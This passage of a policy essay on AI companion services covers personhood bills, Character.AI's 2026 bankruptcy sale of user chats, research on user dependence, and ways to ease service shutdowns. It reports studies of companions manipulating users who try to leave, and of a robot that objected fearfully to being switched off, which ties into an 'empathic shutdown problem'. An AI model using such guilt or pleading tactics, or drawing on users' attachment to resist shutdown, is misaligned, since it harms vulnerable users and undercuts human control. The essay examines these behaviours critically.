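Ohio's bill has made little progress. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and the committee had not approved the bill by the following spring. A year after that hearing, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. The bill lapses when the legislative session ends, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

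Many supporters of bills to deny AI personhood want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, from Straight Arrow News, quotes him as adding that people were starting to try to marry AI companions.

The law can still protect users, because a user's claim against a provider is between two legal persons and the AI is not a party. The Ohio bill even supports holding the provider responsible. It says that an AI cannot be liable for anything, and it requires "owners", defined to include companies that control or operate a system, to supervise it and guard against foreseeable risks. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake.

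Two clauses in the Ohio bill could still hinder efforts to protect users. One makes the "owner or user who directed or employed" an AI responsible for harm it causes, so a provider might argue that a user directed her own companion. That would be a poor defence to a complaint about a shutdown, which only the provider can order. The other clause bans any status analogous to marriage. It might conflict with a statute that gave users the rights of a separated partner, but not with one that required companies to give 60 days' notice.

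These laws also don't reduce users' reliance. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* expresses doubt that declaring AI a non-person will change how children experience talking to it. People can presumably miss a companion as much in Utah as in California, regardless of its legal status.

### Does family-law language endorse the relationship?

In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong argues against extending marriage or kinship to machines. On this view, a society that recognises a marriage declares that the bond deserves its protection, and the bond serves the community in return. A relationship with an AI cannot serve the community, however convincing it feels, and recognising it as kinship would risk reducing people to isolated consumers of products that profit from their loneliness.

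Cheong is writing about marriage, but the worry also applies to borrowing less from family law. If a court awarded "support after separation" from an app, it would imply that the user and the companion had been a couple. A provider could use that in its advertising, and a lonely user might take it as official confirmation that the companion was a partner. The worry is about what the law encourages people to want for themselves, which is separate from the fear that protecting users will lead to rights for AI. Huntington accepts that laws send such messages. She points out that New York suggests these relationships are desirable when it gives older people free companion devices, and that an age limit like the one for alcohol would suggest the opposite.

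The law can, however, protect people in a relationship without recommending the relationship. Legislators extended protection from domestic violence to people who were dating or living together without making them spouses. In *Marvin*, the court enforced agreements between unmarried partners while denying that it was bringing back common-law marriage. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid words such as "partner", "separation" and "bereavement" in a statute about companions, but a much weaker reason to refuse users notice or a copy of their conversations. Users lose nothing if the statute refers only to users and services, because the provider's duty comes from its conduct as a seller.

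Cheong imagines Brad, a rich and solitary novelist who pays five million dollars for a companion called Amer. Amer keeps a single identity for life and is independent of the manufacturer's other products. The two live together for decades and raise Brad's orphaned nephew. Cheong makes the case as sympathetic as possible and still opposes letting people marry machines. Brad already has a lifelong warranty, and the manufacturer must maintain Amer without interfering in the relationship. A company could offer these terms of sale without anyone deciding whether Brad and Amer are a family. The value of those terms to Brad would depend on the company staying in business.

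## When the company fails: bankruptcy and the sale of companions

A provider that runs out of money may be unable to keep even a binding promise to its users. Once it is bankrupt, United States law also requires its managers to raise as much as they can for its creditors. Its most valuable assets include its models and its users' conversations, both of which may be essential to keeping the companions going.

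### Character.AI's collapse

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

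*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the company hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform open and would otherwise wind it down. It linked to support resources and reminded people that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Subscriptions continued, and the company said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features. The company expected the sale to take until the end of November or early December. Users therefore had about seven weeks to prepare, compared with one week for Soulmate's users.

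At first the companions seemed likely to end, because Disney's $20 million offer to license some of the technology left out the app and users' chats. On 14 November Character.AI named an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, set up the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

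Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings had bid $22.5 million in cash and would step in if the deal fell through, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), promised that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but excluded the accounts and data of users under 18.

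As of 6 December, the court had not decided whether to approve the sale. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### How a court-approved sale works

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property outside its ordinary business after notice and a hearing. The company often starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets a minimum price for the auction. Character.AI asked for a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on such terms generally does not take on the old company's debts. A user whom Character.AI had wronged through an earlier disruption would normally have to claim against what was left of the old company.

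These sales move fast because the company is usually losing money. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose $21 million to $24 million in the 80 days from the filing to 31 December, which is nearly all the cash in the winning bid. A judge who postponed the sale to investigate users' privacy could leave the company without enough money to keep the companions running.

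The law does put one special limit on selling personal data. If a company told its customers that it would not transfer their information to outsiders, and that policy was in force when it filed for bankruptcy, there are two ways to go ahead:

1. The sale is consistent with the policy.
2. The court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and approves the sale, having found no showing that it would break other laws.

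Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) notes that Section 363 does not categorically ban sales of personal data. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 11, Bankruptcy*, the ombudsman is an independent adviser who can inform the court about the privacy policy, the likely effects on privacy, other costs and benefits to consumers, and less harmful alternatives. "Costs to consumers" is broad enough to include losing a companion, so an ombudsman could tell the judge about users who are attached to their companions as well as those whose data would be exposed. The judge does not have to follow the advice.

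A company can avoid the strict procedure by writing a privacy policy that allows transfers in a bankruptcy. A judge may still appoint an ombudsman, as one did in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, even though the sale would have complied with its privacy policy. Bradley, a legal scholar, notes that the ombudsman rules apply to only some bankruptcies, and that companies in financial trouble have less reason to worry that exploiting private data will hurt their reputation. A provider that closes without filing for bankruptcy avoids the procedure entirely.

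### What happens to users' contracts and fees

Bankruptcy law also lets a company, with the court's approval, keep useful continuing contracts or transfer them to the buyer, and reject burdensome ones. The Character.AI deal included 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, which the new owner would need to run the companions.

If a bankrupt company rejects a contract, the law treats the rejection as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy. Suppose Ada's provider had promised the user in writing to keep Ada's present version available until 2030. That promise would be far firmer than anything in ordinary terms of service, but the provider could still reject it. The user would then have a claim for damages and would have to wait with the other creditors to be paid.

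Secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of their collateral. Several classes of priority claims are paid next, and ordinary unsecured creditors share whatever remains. Consumers who paid a deposit for services they never received are in the seventh priority class, for up to $3,800 each, according to KMKSC's *New Amendments to U.S. Bankruptcy Code*.

The cap is far above the price of any companion subscription, but the Code does not define "deposit", so it is unclear whether a subscription counts as one. Klayman and Felger, in *What Constitutes a Consumer Deposit for Priority Treatment Under the Bankruptcy Code*, describe a Delaware ruling that prepayments for future flights counted as deposits. The same court had earlier refused to give shop gift cards this priority. An annual companion plan seems closer to the flights, since the customer has paid in advance for a particular service.

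A user with $64 left on her annual plan would get all of it back as a priority creditor, provided there was enough money to pay her class in full. As an ordinary creditor, she would get $6.40 if the company paid ten cents in the dollar. Any damages for distress would almost certainly be an ordinary claim. Someone who paid after the bankruptcy filing would probably rank higher, because the law favours the costs of running a company during bankruptcy.

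Character.AI told the court that its users were not creditors. That is probably right for users who never paid and have no other legal claim. The two winning bids totaled $44.7 million in cash. This is less than the company owed even before the costs of the bankruptcy, so ordinary creditors may well lose money.

### The fight over the chats

On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman and called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without their permission.

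The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered one appointed, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. She had 19 days before the sale hearing to examine the records of millions of people.

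In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI's user data. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and some of the conversations were about self-harm or eating disorders. Their main complaints, listed in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), were that the terms proposed before the auction did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and allowed it to pass the data to another owner without telling anyone. Yet Character.AI had told users in that policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

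Character.AI replied that it was not selling to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs wanted to run the platform and would maintain high privacy standards. This is plausible, since a buyer that only wanted to sell chats would have little reason to take over 58 infrastructure contracts. But a company that buys an app to run it can still sell its data later. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October. Unless the final contract added them, the court would have to put them in its order approving the sale.

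Excluding minors' data only partly answers one of the states' biggest objections. Some children lie about their age when they register, and an 18-year-old's account may hold conversations from when she was 15. The old company would also have the excluded data until it deleted it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) adds that the states feared a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' access.

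The models are also a problem, because Character.AI has said that it trains them on users' interactions. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting children's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models it had built with data improperly collected from children. If a court did the same to Character.AI's main models, adults would lose their companions because of how the company had used children's data.

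### Keeping the companion or deleting the record

For many users, the record of their intimate conversations is part of the companion. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes a product whose users have conversations that last for weeks or months, with every exchange stored on the company's servers. A new owner that gets Ada's memory also gets the medical history of the user's sister. If a court protects that history by deleting the memory, Ada has no record of who the user is.

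| What the court allows | Effect on the companion | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the models, characters and chats | Can continue with its memory | A stranger holds the record |
| Sale of the models and characters, deletion of the chats | Same manner, but no shared past | The new owner gets no chats, though the models may retain some details |
| Deletion of the chats and models | Ends | Strongest protection |

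The conflict affects fewer people than the size of the database suggests. Only about 12 million of Character.AI's 163 million current and past users were still active. For most of the rest, a transfer brought a privacy risk and no benefit. A court could therefore order the company to delete inactive accounts after warning users and giving them a chance to download their data, and to transfer active accounts only with the user's consent. Some people would miss a single email and lose conversations they wanted, so the company would have to warn them early and more than once.

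The user's consent would not protect everyone mentioned in the chats. The sister never agreed that anyone could keep her medical details, let alone sell them. But the company has held those details without her agreement since the user first typed them, and strict limits on what the buyer may do with the chats would protect her better than the user's consent would.

### Earlier sales of personal data

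The ombudsman rules exist largely because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' details and then tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued. Under a proposed settlement, Toysmart could sell its customer list only together with the business, to a buyer in a related market that would follow the original privacy policy. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes these conditions as still the template for sales that would otherwise violate a privacy policy. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have Toysmart destroy the list.

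The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025. An earlier data breach had affected about 7 million customers. The company first told the court it did not need an ombudsman, then proposed a "customer data representative" instead, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data ‘Representative’ in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025). The judge approved an independent ombudsman, the privacy scholar Neil Richards. That summer the court approved the sale of the business for $305 million to a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The non-profit agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

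The 23andMe sale shows that a court can bind a buyer to earlier promises and still get a good price. It offers less guidance on how to keep a service going for its users. Most of 23andMe's customers already had their ancestry results, so they could download a copy, delete their account and lose little. A companion's user can also download her data and delete her account, but she then loses the companion. The right to delete, an important protection for 23andMe's customers, therefore makes her choose between her privacy and keeping the companion.

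### Protection that exists before the money runs out

Once a company is bankrupt, any money it gives users reduces what its creditors receive, and so does giving away software it could have sold. Disney's $20 million bid shows how valuable such software can be. Stronger protection for users would therefore have to be in place while the provider was still solvent.

A provider could set up a wind-down fund to keep the service open for a fixed period after the company fails. The provider would have to put the money in a separate trust, because creditors could otherwise claim it. The EU has a precedent in its rules for companies that sell package holidays, which must have insurance or a similar guarantee to refund customers, and to bring them home if their journey was part of the package.

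The cost depends on what the fund covers. Covering three months of Character.AI's losses would have taken $24 million to $27 million, or a little over $2 per active user. If no more than 5% of users paid, as research on companion apps suggests, that would be at least $40 per paying user. A closing service might avoid some of those losses, which included legal costs, but its subscription income would also fall once people knew it was closing. A small startup could hardly afford such a fund. Paying for 90 days of downloads and customer support would be much cheaper, because storing text costs far less than running a model for millions of people. Requiring a fund for downloads and support is more reasonable, even though it would only preserve users' records and give them time to prepare for losing the relationship.

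A provider could place its software and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) in escrow with an independent agent, who would release them if the service ended. Businesses often make such arrangements for software they depend on. American bankruptcy law lets software licensees keep their rights, including those under a related escrow agreement, after a bankrupt owner rejects the contract. But the law does not make the owner keep servers running, and a court might decide that someone who uses an app has no such licence. The escrow agreement should require release when the service stops, not when the company files for bankruptcy, because courts often refuse to enforce clauses triggered by a bankruptcy filing.

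Even a perfect escrow agreement would help only some users. A provider that rents its model from another company has no weights to deposit. A large model needs expensive computers, and running one would be much harder than installing Moxie's replacement software, which some families struggled to do. Releasing the weights could also expose personal details that a model had memorised, and would let anyone run it without the filters that protect children. It might be better to release them only to a qualified operator, and only after the company had failed to find a buyer, since a buyer would pay less for a model that anyone could download.

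The cheapest safeguard is to require whoever buys a companion service to keep the promises its users relied on. The Toysmart conditions and the 23andMe sale already do this for privacy. Such conditions may lower the sale price, and creditors would bear that loss. But restrictions evidently need not deter buyers. Smirks and Pangs more than doubled its cash offer at an auction whose final terms left out minors' data, although nobody knows what it would have paid without restrictions.

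Privacy conditions alone don't protect attached users. Anyone who takes over a business that loses $8 million a month has to cut costs or raise income quickly, perhaps by switching to a cheaper model or charging for features that used to be free. Users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, as Character.AI promised, and within weeks no longer recognize their companion. A court could ask the buyer to give notice of major changes to personas during its first year, and to keep the export tool working. Neither condition would force the buyer to run the old model at a loss.

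## Whether protection entrenches unhealthy dependence

Conditions that keep a companion running after a sale help its users only if they are better off with it, and some may not be. The Chinese user who modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend grieved when Doubao closed the feature, but the companion had kept her attached to the past. Opponents of continuity rights can argue that many users are in her position, and that a law protecting these bonds would make them harder to break.

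### Attachment, reliance and unhealthy dependence

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) lists four signs that a person is attached to someone: wanting to stay close, feeling distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and drawing enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions, though the evidence for the last is the weakest. None of these signs is harmful in itself, and most happily married people would show all four.

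Reliance is broader than attachment, since someone can rely on a companion to practise difficult conversations without being attached to it. Reliance becomes unhealthy dependence when it harms the user, for example by displacing human contact or persisting against the user's wishes. Ada's user might grieve for months if she lost Ada and still not be dependent in this sense, as long as she sees her friends and can close the app when she wants to.

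Researchers' questionnaires don't always separate attachment from harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used separate scales for "emotional dependence" on a chatbot and "problematic use". The first covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to ordinary attachment. The second is a better measure of harm because it covers excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences. Hours of use are a poor substitute for either scale. The paper cites research on video games in which deeply involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

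### What the experiments found

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion also reduced loneliness over a week of use. Participants had underestimated how much it would help, and the benefit seemed to come mainly from feeling heard.

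According to De Freitas's later review, this relief did not build up from one session to the next, so a user who lost the companion would probably lose the relief too.

The review also describes several longer trials, with mixed results. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. In a 2026 experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues, texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In another 2026 trial, which De Freitas helped to run, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being than students who didn't have the app.

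The results differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. A companion may well be better than no company but worse than a person. For someone who has nobody to text, the relevant comparison is with no company.

In the largest of these trials, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, both changes could have had another cause, such as the time of year.

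People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and less sociable, with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. It is the trial's most worrying result, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer.

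The results from random assignment are less alarming. People assigned to discuss personal matters, as one might with a companion, ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics. The expressive voice led to less dependence than text, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but the voices lost their advantages among heavy users.

Most participants were also very light users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, the heaviest user averaged 28, and 72% had never tried a companion app. The trial is weak evidence about someone like the Chinese postgraduate who talked to her companion for more than five hours a day.

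### A year of using Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who already used Character.AI. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using it. Those who had used it intensively at first tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship at the follow-up.

People who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for their well-being a year earlier. The link ran mainly through time spent with other people. A user whose engagement was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of this indirect link:

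$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.024$$

This number is very small. On a 100-point well-being scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about a third of a point. The remaining direct link was −0.06, which could be due to chance.

It is also unclear what caused what. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with well-being. Someone who had moved to a new town and lost touch with friends might have turned to Character.AI as a result. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did had started with lower well-being on average. The researchers corrected for this statistically but acknowledge that the correction can't remove every bias.

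Even so, this is probably the best long-term evidence for opponents of continuity rights. It links lower well-being to sustained engagement, which a continuity right would help preserve. Heavy use at the first survey did not predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for current use. People who had cut down therefore showed no clear lasting harm, though most had presumably done so by choice.

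### What users write on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, ran a quasi-experiment, a method for approximating a randomised trial when researchers can't decide who gets the treatment. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika and matched 1,984 of them with thousands of similar people who posted about ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants, or neither. Then they compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum, or an equivalent date for the comparison groups.

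Compared with the other groups, the share of Replika users' posts that a computer program labelled as lonely rose by about half a percentage point, and the share labelled as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Signs of depression also increased.

Much of the difference in loneliness arose because the comparison groups' use of lonely language fell while the Replika users' barely changed. Having a companion might have stopped people from recovering, but matching can produce the same pattern even if the companion had no effect. If researchers match a chronically lonely Replika user with someone who had one bad year, the second person will probably improve whatever happens to the first.

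Yuan and colleagues identified the Replika users they studied through posts written from January 2023 onwards. Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika that February, so some of the distress that appears to come from having a companion may be a reaction to losing one.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many had started using the apps out of curiosity or loneliness, and some came to fear losing a companion they considered irreplaceable. They valued the emotional support and said it made them more confident with people, but some described relying on it too much and withdrawing from others.

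Teenagers describe a similar mixture. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts describe companions as a comfort and a way to explore identity or rehearse relationships. They also describe emotional dependence, trouble at school and companions replacing human company. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. The study can't show how common any of this is, because its search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems.

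Namvarpour and colleagues trace part of the dependence to the providers. When a companion's memory requires a subscription, or a new model changes how the companion behaves, an emotionally attached user also becomes dependent on the company's prices and technical decisions.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

Some companions make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the companions on six popular apps responded to a goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, and then they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app and counted the replies that used emotional manipulation.

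| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions implied that the user was hurting them, hinted at something interesting they had yet to say, or described physically holding the user back. The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, suggests that a companion can be supportive without pleading.

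The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and said goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds. All five tactics in the experiment kept people talking longer. Curiosity and anger helped explain this, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

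This is direct evidence that companions can prolong use against people's wishes, though only by a minute or so and with a companion they had just met. De Freitas predicts a stronger effect on attached users. When a companion acts hurt, it also appeals to the user's desire to look after someone, so leaving means abandoning someone who seems to need help as well as giving up a source of comfort.

### Would users invest more in a bond that seemed safe?

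People often take more risks when someone else will cover their losses. If the law guaranteed that Ada would continue, Ada's user might confide in Ada more and put less effort into seeing friends. The Character.AI survey makes this plausible, since intensive use at the start predicted more confiding and companionship later. But none of these studies compared users with a guarantee to users without one.

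People already form strong bonds without protection. Replika users "married" companions that its maker, Luka, could change overnight. Insecurity may make a bond less healthy. People whose attachment figures are unreliable tend to become anxious and seek more reassurance, and De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates could have this effect on companion users. If so, a woman who never knows which version of her companion Ada will answer might check on Ada more often. This is a hypothesis, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that security makes users careless.

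The effect would also depend on what the law guaranteed. A guarantee that Ada would exist for ten years might well lead her user to plan her life around Ada, while a right to 60 days' warning would remind the user that Ada could be shut down.

Refusing any protection to discourage attachment would also hurt people who are already attached. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some could not afford therapy, and others had moved away from their friends or did not want to burden them. "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't," one said. Vecchione and colleagues think the chatbots' design deepened users' reliance, but also that what looks like overreliance may reflect a lack of other care. Suddenly taking the chatbot away from someone who lacks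 other care would not provide that care.

Sudden withdrawal could be a serious risk for a few users. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These reports don't prove that Replika saved anyone's life, but together with the distress researchers have measured after disruptions, they are a good reason not to treat sudden withdrawal as a cure for dependence.

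### Would providers sell permanence?

A provider that had to keep personas available could use the obligation as a selling point. It might advertise a companion that it legally can't take away, and charge extra for it. Users would pay more to keep their companions as they grew more attached. Providers that already let their companions beg users to stay would have little reason not to profit from that attachment too.

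The opposite effect is also possible. If a provider has to help users through the end of a relationship, every attached user is a future expense, so the duty might discourage it from cultivating attachment in the first place. This is an attractive argument, but the numbers may not favour it. Suppose an attached user brings in $60 a year more than a casual one, helping her through an ending would cost $15, and the chance of a disruption in any year is one in ten. The expected cost is then:

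$$0.1 \times \$15 = \$1.50 \text{ a year}$$

A company would still earn far more by encouraging attachment. An email warning costs almost nothing however attached its readers are, so a duty to send one would deter even less. More expensive duties, such as individual support for distressed users, would deter more, but they might also lead providers to make their companions colder, which would disrupt existing users. Costs that arise when a company closes would deter it even less if it expects to go bankrupt, unless it has to set the money aside beforehand.

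Legislators should therefore not rely on continuity duties to stop manipulation. A ban on pleading with users who say goodbye would address it directly, and Flourish shows that a provider could comply. Legislators could also limit what providers may promise. A company could truthfully say that it gives 60 days' notice, but should not be allowed to present this as a promise that the companion will always be there.

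### Would safety changes become harder?

Removing a manipulative habit also changes a companion's persona. Suppose Ada has always asked her user not to leave, and the provider stops this because it keeps people up late. The user might find the new Ada cold, and experiments on users of companion apps suggest that such coldness is what makes people mourn. A user with a right to the same persona could demand the return of the behaviour that made it hard to leave.

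Knox and colleagues describe a more general danger, which they call the empathic shutdown problem. The traditional shutdown problem in AI safety is whether an AI system will let people turn it off. The empathic version is whether people who feel for a companion will be willing to turn it off, even if they believe it is dangerous. Knox and colleagues compare this reluctance to protecting a relative who has committed a crime.

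In a 2018 experiment, a small humanoid robot objected fearfully to being switched off. Participants left it on more often than they did a robot that had not objected, and many gave compassion as a reason. Even a moderately addictive companion could do serious harm if its users prevented the company from withdrawing it, because small harms to many people could add up to a large one.

Strong continuity rights could make this problem worse. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after users protested, although no court had ordered it to. If those users had held a legal right to keep the model, withdrawing it would have been harder for OpenAI, even if the company had discovered a serious danger.

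This is a good argument against giving users a veto, but a much weaker one against giving them a right to an explanation, a refund or a copy of their conversations, because a provider can supply all of these after an emergency shutdown. People who have their records and a chance to say goodbye may also be less inclined to fight a shutdown, though researchers would need to test this.

A safety exception gives companies a reason to describe commercial decisions as safety measures. The exception should therefore excuse a company from waiting before making a change, but not from telling users what it did and why, and it should last only as long as the danger. A company that switches to a cheaper model can plan the change months ahead, so it can hardly claim that it had no time to warn users.

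### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Companies sometimes protect users by disrupting their access to AI companions. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, with 27 days' notice. It limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, planned to lower the limit in stages, and said they would still be able to make videos and stories with characters. Knox and colleagues attribute the ban to bad publicity and to lawsuits against the company, several of them over teenagers' suicides.

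De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. De Freitas also suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to companions that seem to need them, because adolescents are sensitive to social cues before their impulse control has fully developed.

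A right to keep one's companion would have had the bad result of letting a 15-year-old challenge a measure meant to protect him. Evidence that companions cause lasting harm to teenagers in general is still thin, but the possible harm includes death, and the law already restricts what children can buy for weaker reasons. A child's loss of a companion does not justify continuing the relationship, though it is a reason to end it carefully, as family law requires when the state separates a child from a bad parent.

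It is harder to say how quickly the company should have acted. If the chats were dangerous enough to ban, each day of delay exposed teenagers to more danger. But an overnight ban could have endangered teenagers who depended on a companion and had told nobody else about their problems. A shrinking daily limit is a sensible compromise, because it reduces exposure immediately and gives them time to find other support. But if a character is encouraging a child to hurt himself, the company should remove it at once.

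Teenagers may also get round a ban, because it is difficult to tell who is under age from text alone. In a test of the program that Namvarpour and colleagues used, teenagers had written 95% of the posts it classified as theirs, but it missed 26% of teenagers' posts. A provider with similar error rates would fail to block about a quarter of its teenage users and would cut off some adults by mistake. Providers can reduce these errors by checking identity documents, but users then have to give them more personal information.

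Others may move to a different app, and some of the alternatives are worse. In the study of goodbyes, companions on PolyBuzz and Talkie used manipulation about twice as often as those on Character.AI. The study doesn't show how many teenagers switched, but one company's ban protects them only if its competitors also ban them or someone helps them stop. Character.AI could have helped by directing them to people they could talk to. A copy of their conversations would also have been appropriate for many of them, but perhaps not for a child whose companion had encouraged self-harm.

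### Prolonging a bond and easing its end

Some protections prolong a bond, such as keeping an old version available indefinitely or restoring a persona whenever users demand it. Others, such as advance warning and a planned farewell, make the end of a bond easier. In the evidence on dependence, continued heavy use is linked to lower well-being, which counts mainly against protections that prolong bonds. None of this evidence suggests that sudden endings are good for people.

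Knox and colleagues regard both endless relationships and abrupt endings as harmful. Some Replika users feel guilty about neglecting or deleting a companion, so they may continue the relationship out of duty. Knox and colleagues suggest designing companions that become more independent over time or reach the end of a story. Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset many children. In a later version, a well-kept Tamagotchi could grow up, find a partner and leave. But adults might resent a companion that left them for their own good, so a planned departure would work best if users knew about it when they signed up or could choose it.

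A provider can avoid careless changes to a running companion without committing to keep it for any particular length of time. If De Freitas is right about anxious attachment, avoiding such changes may make the relationship healthier. The evidence on dependence gives little reason to oppose this, as long as the provider can still remove harmful behaviour.

Some measures can either prolong a bond or help to end it. Keeping the old version available for a month gives a user time to say goodbye, but permanent access may mean she never has to. A user can keep an exported archive as a memento or use it to build a replacement, as many of the Chinese users who moved their companions to other services did. A provider can't know what a particular person will do with it. For adults, the average harms in these studies are too small and uncertain to justify withholding everyone's records because some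 people would use them to start again.

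## Notice, access to old versions, export and planned endings

Providers can soften a disruption in several ways, at very different costs. A warning email is nearly free, while running an old model for a few hundred people can cost more than those people pay.

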